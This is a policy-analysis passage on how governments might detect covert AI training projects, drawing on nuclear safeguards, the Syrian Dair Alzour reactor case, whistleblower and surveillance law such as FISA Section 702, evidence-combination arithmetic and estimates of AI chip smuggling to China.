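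Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and largely missed an extensive secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991. Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader powers in states that accept it. These states must report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice and within agreed legal limits.

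These duties would not cover some of the most likely state AI projects. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and they choose which civil facilities to open to the IAEA. A secret Chinese reactor built to power a data centre might not break any safeguards rules.

### Fuel, construction and heat

A reactor uses so little fuel that deliveries are a poor way to find it. A plant that generates 100 MW of electricity at one-third efficiency produces 300 MW of heat, and its fuel needs follow from that:

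fuel per year = thermal power × 365 days ÷ burn-up

A conventional reactor gets about 45,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel before the operator replaces it, a measure called burn-up. At that burn-up, the plant would use about 2.4 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, which could arrive on one lorry. Last Energy expects each core to last about six years, so an observer outside the gate might wait years to see a delivery.

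Fuel suppliers are a good place to look for evidence of an unlicensed reactor. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does, and only a few companies and governments can produce it in quantity. These producers know who bought it, and exporting countries usually require assurances about its use. A state that mines its own uranium can avoid these suppliers by choosing a reactor that runs on natural uranium.

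A large reactor is exposed to detection for years during construction, because the builders have to excavate, pour heavily reinforced concrete and install large steel vessels. Smaller designs may shorten that period. Last Energy plans to build its reactors in a factory, move them by road and assemble them quickly on site. Each reactor sits inside a 1,000-ton sealed steel containment, and delivering that much steel to a data centre would be unusual.

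A running reactor also releases a lot of heat. The 100 MW plant gives off 200 MW of waste heat. The chips' electricity ends up as heat too, so the whole site releases about 300 MW, three times as much as a data centre that draws 100 MW from the grid. If the plant were cooled by river water that warmed by 10 °C, it would need nearly 5 cubic metres of water per second. Thermal images could show the warm outflow or the hot cooling towers. A reactor buried in a borehole, as Deep Fission proposes, would still have to release this heat.

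An analyst could compare the heat a site releases with its visible sources of energy. A site that releases 300 MW of heat without a large power line, a gas pipeline or regular fuel deliveries would be very hard to explain without a reactor. A secret reactor would probably make a private company's project easier to find, because nuclear suppliers, specialist staff and years of construction would add to the evidence the data centre already leaves.

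### Radioactive gases

When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments are radioactive gases. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so finding it suggests a recent release. Krypton-85 takes nearly 11 years to do the same and builds up in the atmosphere, which makes a new source hard to distinguish from old ones. Sensitive instruments can detect both gases far from their source, and analysts can use wind records to estimate where the gas came from.

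Monitoring the air for radioactive xenon and krypton is better at detecting nuclear tests and plutonium production than reactors that only make electricity. While a reactor runs, the metal tubes around its fuel hold in nearly all of these gases. Most of the krypton escapes only if someone later dissolves the used fuel to extract plutonium, which a data centre operator would have no reason to do. Factories that make medical isotopes also release far more xenon than a normal power reactor, so a detection could easily be a false alarm.

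### Why antineutrinos suit known sites

Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass. Each splitting atom leads to the release of about six. A reactor can't contain them because they pass through concrete, rock and the Earth itself. They also pass through detectors, so few are caught. A typical detector counts pairs of light flashes, a fraction of a millisecond apart, produced when an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus in a tank of liquid.

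The PROSPECT experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee provides a measured rate. Its 4-tonne detector stood about 8 metres from a research reactor producing 85 MW of heat. In its first results, from 2018, it recorded 25,461 antineutrinos in 33 days of reactor operation, or about 770 a day. The rate rises in proportion to the reactor's power and the detector's mass, and falls with the square of the distance:

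daily count ≈ 770 × (thermal power ÷ 85 MW) × (8 m ÷ distance)² × (detector mass ÷ 4 tonnes)

For the 100 MW plant, with its 300 MW of heat, this gives:

| Distance | 4-tonne detector | 1,000-tonne detector |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 280 a day | Impractical so close |
| 100 m | 17 a day | 4,400 a day |
| 1 km | 1 every 6 days | 44 a day |
| 10 km | 1 every 19 months | 3 a week |
| 100 km | 1 every 157 years | 1 or 2 a year |

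The detector also records false signals, mainly from cosmic rays. PROSPECT, which had little shielding overhead, recorded several hundred a day. One real signal every six days would be impossible to pick out among them. Burying the detector removes most of the false signals but raises the cost, and it doesn't block antineutrinos from lawful power stations.

If each underground 1,000-tonne detector covered a radius of 10 km, a government would need at least 590 of them to cover Syria, which has an area of about 185,000 square kilometres. China's JUNO experiment detects power stations from farther away, at 53 km, but it uses 20,000 tonnes of liquid and the stations produce nearly 90 times as much heat as the plant in the table.

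The method is more promising at a site that inspectors already know. At 25 metres, the small detector could measure the reactor's power to within about 10 per cent in a day or so, provided inspectors had first measured the false signals with the reactor off. For a data centre with no utility meter, that reading would set an upper limit on the electricity it could use. A reactor producing 300 MW of heat can power at most about 77,000 H100s.

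### The Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, also called al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence had identified the building as a reactor.

The first evidence, from 2001 onwards, pointed to contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials, which had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 analysts judged from who was taking part that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they had no location. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dair Alzour region. A search of satellite images then found a large, unidentified building in a remote area.

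Analysts couldn't tell from the images what the building was. It already looked complete from outside, and they saw no large electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system that would suggest a reactor. Extra walls and a roof had changed its outline, which would otherwise have resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The only high-quality images in the archive also showed the finished exterior.

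In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building, some of them during construction. They showed a steel liner for a reactor vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes like the one at Yongbyon. Analysts linked the photographs to the building by matching its windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. By then it had been under construction for about six years and was nearly finished.

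Syria had not loaded fuel into its reactor when Israel attacked it. The reactor therefore never produced waste heat, radioactive gases or antineutrinos, so even a perfect network of sensors for those signals would have missed it.

IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had demolished what remained of the building, cleared the site and buried the debris. Their samples contained processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria attributed the uranium to Israeli missiles, which the agency considered improbable given the shape and distribution of the particles. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence, because the graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity and the steel also had ordinary uses.

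The water system was harder for Syria to explain. Its pumps could have cooled a reactor producing 25 MW of heat, and a pipe ran from the building back to the river. Syria said the building was for missile-related military use and the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about 5 km away. But the pumps were not connected to that plant until after the bombing, and a missile building would not have needed so much water.

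Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. The commission said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it under its safeguards agreement, including Code 3.1. The next month, the agency's board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency also complained that states with relevant information had not provided it in time. If Israel or the United States had shared the photographs in spring 2007, inspectors could have asked to see the building while it still stood.

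Better evidence emerged only after the fall of President Assad in December 2024. According to Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a hidden store in July 2026, and inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. A reactor like Yongbyon's holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods were roughly one full load. Inspectors had not found the store through accounting or visits in the 19 years since the bombing. Israel may already have known about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had spent two years watching a site where, according to Israeli officials, Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project.

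Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. News agencies differ on how firmly the IAEA's confidential report of September 2026 identifies the building as a reactor. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) says the report confirmed that the building was "very likely" a reactor, while *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) presents the reactor as established fact. The fuel rods leave little doubt that the building was a reactor. The IAEA board ended its finding of non-compliance against Syria on 9 September.

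The reactor's purpose is still disputed. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026). Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, according to *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026).

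### What carries over to data centres

The Syrian reactor would have released 25 MW of heat, about as much as a data centre with 19,000 H100s. That many chips could complete the 10^26 run in five months. American analysts found the reactor building only after other intelligence had pointed them to the region, and they needed photographs from inside to recognise it. A hidden data centre of that size would be harder to hide in one respect, because it would need a large electricity supply. The Syrian site had no power lines or switching equipment, which was one reason the Americans concluded that the reactor was not for generating electricity.

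Investigators could test an operator's explanation of a suspected data centre much as the IAEA tested Syria's, by asking whether the cooling fits the building's stated purpose and whether the purchases match their declared use. They would have no equivalent of the IAEA's physical samples, because chips leave no radioactive trace, whereas uranium particles remained in the soil at Dair Alzour after Syria removed the building. Once an operator has taken the servers away, inspectors may find only an empty hall with transformers and cooling units, which many lawful businesses also use.

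Used reactor fuel also preserves a record of its history, because its composition changes as the reactor runs. An ordinary AI chip carries no comparable record of the operations it has performed. Logs could provide one, but the operator can delete them.

Material accounting applies better to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. States could start without new technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. The count would miss any chips that had never entered the accounting system, as was the case with Syria's uranium.

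The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, and that figure can't fall much over time because of physical limits. The number of chips needed to train an AI model of a given ability, however, falls every year, so AI inspectors would have to keep lowering the quantity they try to account for.

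## Informants, intercepted communications and the law on interception

A covert AI project needs researchers to design the training, technicians to keep the servers running, and builders and suppliers who know roughly what they delivered. Any of them may reveal a project that is too small for satellites or power meters to find. Research on better training methods is especially hard to detect without informants. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

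The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know about the project:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In this formula, n is the number of people who know enough to report the project, and p is the chance that each of them will. DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors to its R1 model. For a team that size, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent if each member had a 1 per cent chance of reporting, and 18 per cent if each had a 0.1 per cent chance. Nobody has a good estimate of p for AI researchers. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but a loyal or frightened team may stay silent together.

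The number of people who know about a covert AI project may also fall. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect, and these systems are much harder to detect than human researchers.

### Eight ways to look for covert projects

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a hypothetical international ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight of them target covert projects, and the table gives these in Scher's order of priority. Intelligence agencies and police already use several of the methods for other purposes.

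| Priority | Mechanism | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whistleblowers | Rewards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| 2 | Intelligence gathering on known high-risk people and organisations | Ordinary intelligence work |
| 3 | Intelligence gathering to find unknown ones | Searches for secret weapons programmes |
| 4 | Interviews with researchers and officials | Interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
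| 5 | International search warrants and inspections | Short-notice inspections under the same convention, which no state has yet used |
| 6 | Public orders from leaders to comply | A 1973 order telling CIA staff to report activities outside the agency's charter |
| 7 | Polygraphs and other lie detection | Screening of CIA and National Security Agency (NSA) staff |
| 8 | Sting operations | Police work on drugs, terrorism and weapons purchases |

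The order reflects an informal weighing of likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and difficulty. Scher concedes that the sixth mechanism discourages covert projects but doesn't detect them, so it isn't verification in the usual sense.

Polygraphs deserve their low rank because screening large groups with them would flag many innocent people. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that a test accurate enough to catch eight of the ten spies in a workforce of 10,000 would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so screening them all would produce a similar or larger number of false alarms. Scher suggests using even weak results to prompt further investigation, but with so many false alarms that would be practical only for a short list of suspects.

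### Whistleblowers and informants

Whistleblowers can be technicians as well as senior scientists. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave *The Sunday Times* photographs of the plant's interior in 1986, and outside experts used them to estimate the size of Israel's secret arsenal. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Someone inside a hidden data centre could similarly photograph the racks or copy a training log, which would show what the chips are doing when meters and satellite images do not.

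American law protects whistleblowers unevenly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, stops developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but it covers only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents. An electrician or a server technician would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report a suspected offence, and secretly training a large model breaks no federal AI law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report a serious danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

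The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards. It also covers only reports of suspected breaches, and a company that never intends to sell its model in Europe may not have committed one.

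Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) offers similar shares for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, but a tip about an export offence qualifies only through a related case. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would have BIS pay for tips about export violations directly. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of a transaction. If it collected the maximum fine and paid out 10 to 30 per cent, a tip about $160 million of smuggled chips, the amount in Operation Gatekeeper, could earn $32 million to $96 million.

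A share of a fine gives whistleblowers no incentive to report a foreign state's project, because nobody can fine it. Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower and their family instead. Intelligence agencies can also recruit an informant inside the project, who can answer follow-up questions and stay in place as the work changes. But an informant may lie, exaggerate or repeat rumours. The 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which Scher cites as a guide to methods, found that some of Britain's main sources on Iraqi weapons had been unreliable. An informant's report is much stronger if a separate record, such as that of a chip purchase, supports it.

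Interviews have a similar weakness when the interviewee's government controls the setting. In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked to interview about 11 people in Baghdad and none would speak without an Iraqi official present. Scher proposes that a researcher's home country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but this would also make it harder for the researcher to speak freely about a secret state project.

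### Careers, publications and bank reports

Scientists who stop publishing can also reveal a covert project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb programme. An analyst could look for AI researchers who leave their employers, stop publishing and move to the same town. The IAEA already reviews scientific literature to check what states declare, and Scher thinks this practice could transfer easily to AI.

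Researchers disappearing from the scientific literature would be a weaker signal today than in 1942, because leading AI companies keep much of their research private and new start-ups often hide their plans. Most researchers who stop publishing have changed jobs. The method is better for suggesting whom to interview than for showing that a project exists.

Bank records can help connect those people to equipment. US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they suspect a crime. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to add a standard phrase to reports about suspected evasion of export controls, so that investigators could find them. A report can include the payer, the recipient and the amount. Money from China was part of the evidence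 in Operation Gatekeeper.

A bank has no reason to report an ordinary purchase of servers by a company with a plausible business, and it can't tell how the company will use them. Scher also suggests using financial intelligence to find chip rentals and hiring. Monthly payments to a cloud provider or salaries for a new group of highly paid staff could reveal a project that bought no chips, though thousands of lawful companies make the same kinds of payments.

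### How Section 702 works

Intercepted messages can reveal a project's purpose and members, and may lead investigators to its location. The main American law for collecting them from companies is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has formally lapsed but still operates under earlier court approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains the procedure. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching their messages to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the court approves the rules, the government can order phone, email and cloud companies to help, without seeking its approval for each target.

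Section 702 targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States. Analysts choose each target individually and collect messages through identifiers such as email addresses. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) counts about 349,823 targets in 2025.

The court has approved collection on terrorism, foreign governments, proliferation and drugs. An official running a secret state AI project would probably fall under the foreign governments category. A private foreign company that trained a model in secret would fit these categories less clearly, unless it had government links or smuggled controlled technology.

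Staff of the board (PCLOB) call the programme crucial for intercepting illicit shipments and keeping advanced American technology from hostile states. They report that 89 per cent of one category of FBI reporting on emerging and disruptive technologies relied on it in the second half of the 2025 fiscal year. But the public version of their report describes no case involving AI chips or a hidden AI project. The figures come largely from the agencies themselves, and the board had only one member when its staff published them. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the document was "not a real PCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

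Section 702 can't be used to target anyone inside the United States, or an American anywhere, so the government couldn't use it to target an American laboratory that hid a training run in Texas. But if one of the laboratory's engineers wrote to a foreign target, the government could collect that exchange. Officials call this incidental collection. The FBI can then search part of the stored material for the engineer's name without a warrant, although an FBI supervisor or lawyer usually has to approve the search.

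CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that the official count of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics dispute the fall because for some time the FBI did not count searches that used a filter to pick out people in contact with a target. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to such filters but approved another year of collection. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that the court's opinion was still secret in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for publishing it or a summary.

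Privacy advocates want agents to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. In KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, responds that agencies shouldn't need further permission to use what they have lawfully collected. His argument is strongest when an agent needs a quick answer about an imminent threat. Investigations of covert AI projects tend to take months, so the delay from getting a warrant would usually matter less.

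### The dispute over data centres

Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 the surveillance court sided with a company that refused to help because it said it wasn't one. The judges found that the company did not itself let users send or receive messages. It ran a data-centre service, according to sources cited in the National Criminal Justice Association's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*.

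Congress widened the definition in April 2024. It now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. Homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels are exempt. The law firm ZwillGen argued in *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), written shortly before the vote, that the wording still covered data centres, commercial landlords, and even delivery workers, cleaners and utilities with access to the equipment. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for privacy reforms, says the government chose broad language to avoid revealing the kind of company it had in mind.

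In response, Garland (2024), then President Biden's attorney general, wrote to Senate leaders committing the Justice Department to using the definition only for the type of company in the court case. He said the number of such companies was "extremely small" and promised a report to Congress every six months. He also pointed out that the change did not affect who could be a target, so the government could not use it to spy on a data centre's American customers.

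That promise isn't part of the law. Senator Warner later tried to narrow the definition, but his language never passed. Laperruque told CyberScoop that the Trump administration had made no such commitment, while the oversight board's staff say the government reports that it has kept to the limits. Both statements can be true, and outsiders can't check whether the government keeps to the limits because the list of companies is classified. In 2026, members of both houses introduced bills to narrow the definition or repeal the change.

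The wider definition would matter most to investigators if a foreign project rented computers in an American-run data centre. The operator might have to help collect a target's communications even if it provided only the building and equipment. Section 702 doesn't require operators to look for or report large training runs, so the government would need to have already chosen the target.

### The lapse in 2026

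Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and Congress passed two short stopgaps. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to extend the law to 2029, with tighter controls on FBI searches but no warrant requirement. The House had also attached a ban on a government digital currency, and on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). The House then rejected a short extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Democrats had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence.

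Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until their expiry dates, and the current one expires on 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected.

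If the approval ends without a new law, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could probably get an order for the known head of a Chinese state laboratory, but it would have much more trouble following a chain of unfamiliar contacts towards a project whose members it had not yet identified.

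Section 702 of FISA was still lapsed on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Clayton and other officials want Congress to restore it quickly. Warner says Congress can do this in 2026 only by attaching it to a larger bill. Twenty-seven civil society groups oppose using the annual defence bill because members would get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center disputes the urgency, arguing that a new application to the court would extend the current approval until the judges ruled.

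### Executive Order 12333

Section 702 is less useful against people who don't use American services, and most staff of a secret project in China probably don't. Intelligence agencies can try to intercept their messages abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order sets general rules for American intelligence work, including the recruitment of informants. It doesn't require a court's approval to target foreigners abroad, but it doesn't let agencies compel companies to help, so they have to rely on their own equipment, foreign partners or voluntary cooperation.

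Supporters of this arrangement argue that agencies need to move quickly between foreign targets and that judges are poorly placed to supervise operations overseas. Critics reply that Americans' messages also travel through foreign cables and servers, so agencies can collect them without the court review that Section 702 provides. Agencies must follow rules approved by the attorney general when they handle such messages, but a president can change those rules more easily than a statute. The public also knows much less about the scale of this collection.

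The lapse of Section 702 could make the government rely more on presidential powers. In June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked for a draft executive order to cover any gap in surveillance. An order could direct agencies to collect more abroad, but it could not easily replace American companies' legal duty to cooperate.

### Buying data

Agencies can also buy information from data brokers, which collect it from phone apps, websites and other businesses. Location records could show which phones are at an isolated building every working day and where they are at night. If several of them were previously at an AI company during the day, an investigator would have good reason to look at the building more closely. No agency has said it buys data for this purpose, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone-location data, including data from the United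 States, and did not believe it needed a warrant.

Supporters of these purchases argue that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records, so a ban would put American agencies at a disadvantage. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and other groups (2026) counter that agencies buy Americans' sensitive records to avoid the courts. That objection is particularly strong for a broad search, because finding one unusual group of commuters means examining the movements of many people under no suspicion.

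The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not. Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee included restrictions in their 2026 bill to renew Section 702, along with a warrant requirement for reading Americans' messages. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, objects that data brokers have "nothing to do with this authority". The two powers are legally separate, as he says, but an agency can combine the results. It could use purchased location data to identify a foreign engineer who visits a suspicious site, then collect the engineer's messages under Section 702 after they go home.

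## Combining the evidence and estimating what is missed

Covert projects are rare, so even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when an agency applies it to thousands of sites. An agency that searched phone-location data for unusual groups of commuters would find many, nearly all doing lawful work. Searches for flat electricity loads, cooling towers or large chip orders would also turn up mostly lawful activity. Combining several kinds of evidence helps a great deal if their errors are unrelated, and much less if they aren't.

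### One site among 20,000

Suppose that one data centre out of 20,000 is covert. The total is realistic, since it lies in the middle of the estimated range for data centres worldwide that draw at least 0.1 MW. Suppose also that an agency has a test that flags 95 per cent of covert sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful ones. The test will probably catch the covert site, but it will also flag about 200 lawful ones. The chance that any particular flagged site is the covert one is:

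0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) ≈ 0.5 per cent

The agency has cut its list from 20,000 sites to about 200. The shorter list is useful but would not justify a raid on any of the sites. If the agency checks them with another test of the same quality, and the errors of the two tests are independent, only about two lawful sites will remain on the list. Each remaining site then has about a 31 per cent chance of being unlawful.

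| Tests that must all flag a site | Covert sites flagged, on average | Lawful sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.90 | 2 | 31% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.86 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Two, when 30% of the lawful sites flagged by one test are also flagged by the other | 0.90 | 60 | 1.5% |

Each added requirement also makes an agency more likely to miss the covert site. An agency that acts only when three tests agree has a 14 per cent chance of missing it. Investigating every site flagged by at least one of two independent tests would almost certainly include the covert one, but also about 400 lawful ones.

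In practice, investigators rarely know their error rates. Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on a small sample, in which it caught every large data centre but missed all four small ones. Nobody knows how often an informant's report is wrong. Investigators also have to guess how many covert sites exist. A site flagged by one test would have a 4.5 per cent chance of being covert if there were ten such sites, and no chance if there were none.

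A good tip can be worth more than another test. If an informant correctly places the covert site in a region with 50 data centres, a site there that one test flags has a 66 per cent chance of being the covert one. If the informant has only an even chance of being right, the figure is still about 49 per cent. American analysts found the Syrian reactor in much this way, by searching satellite images after other intelligence had pointed to Dair Alzour.

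### Why independence is the weak assumption

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power, and the reverse. That is a good reason to use both, but their false alarms are probably related. For example, a cold store with a large, steady load is much more likely than an average building to have a lot of cooling equipment. In the last row of the table, this leaves 60 false alarms instead of two, so the second test adds very little.

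Lawful data centres are even harder to distinguish from covert ones, because both buy chips and hire engineers. More evidence that a building contains AI chips doesn't help. Investigators need evidence of something a lawful operator would not normally have, such as a false end-user statement or a server whose serial number belongs to a buyer in another country. Even a trusted power meter inside the building can miss a large amount of undeclared work.

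Two tests can also miss the same site for the same reason. If each test independently misses 5 per cent of covert sites, only one site in 400 will escape both. But a government that can hide a building from satellites probably also controls the electricity company and can frighten the staff into silence. In the worst case, both tests miss the same sites, and 5 per cent still go undetected.

Pieces of evidence are less likely to fail for the same reason if they concern different stages of a project. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report, sourced to a US official, that the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips and had a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia. The United States was reportedly unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Purchase records would have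 been a valuable check on its belief, because they come from different people and places than evidence about the site.

### The aluminium tubes in Iraq

The American assessment of Iraq in 2002 shows the risk of reading too much into purchases. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and in 2001 officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US agencies judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They treated the attempted purchase as important evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

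The CIA's analysts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, citing the strength of the metal, the precise dimensions, the high price and the secrecy of the purchase. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and more likely to be for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived centrifuge programme, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the tubes had been for rockets.

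The four signs looked like four separate reasons for suspicion, but the rocket explanation accounted for all of them. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes without permission for either purpose, so Iraq would have hidden a purchase for rockets as well. One way to judge a piece of evidence is to compare how likely it is under each explanation:

strength of evidence = chance of seeing it if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false

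The test in the example above has a strength of 95 (95 per cent divided by 1 per cent). The secrecy of the tube purchase had a strength of little more than 1. The same goes for the secrecy of a Chinese company that buys smuggled servers, because it has reason to hide the purchase whether it is building a shopping assistant or working on a secret state project. The secrecy is good evidence of an export offence but poor evidence of what the servers are for.

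### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Researchers have studied smuggled chips more closely than any other part of the hidden supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Together, those chips could perform 22 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, although dealers have probably spread them among many buyers.

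The estimate rests partly on evidence that chips were diverted from the lawful supply chain. Epoch AI collected cases involving about 157,000 chips from indictments and press investigations. Because many are newer models, their combined computing power equals that of about 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that total. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI relies on a press report that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

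The total needs correcting in both directions, because some of these chips may never have reached China and other smuggling has gone undetected. In simplified form, the calculation is:

chips smuggled = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The researchers ran the estimate as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range. In the Supermicro case, the value of the servers that reached China varies from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it. In the Megaspeed case, the number of diverted chips varies from zero to 50,000. The computer calculates a result from these values and repeats the process many times, and the spread of results gives the final range.

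The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share that investigators have detected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if they have detected only 10 per cent, and less than 190,000 if they have detected 80 per cent. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

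Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax evasion is a weak comparison for chip smuggling because tax authorities can audit people at random to learn how much evasion they normally miss. Nobody has done that with buyers of AI chips.

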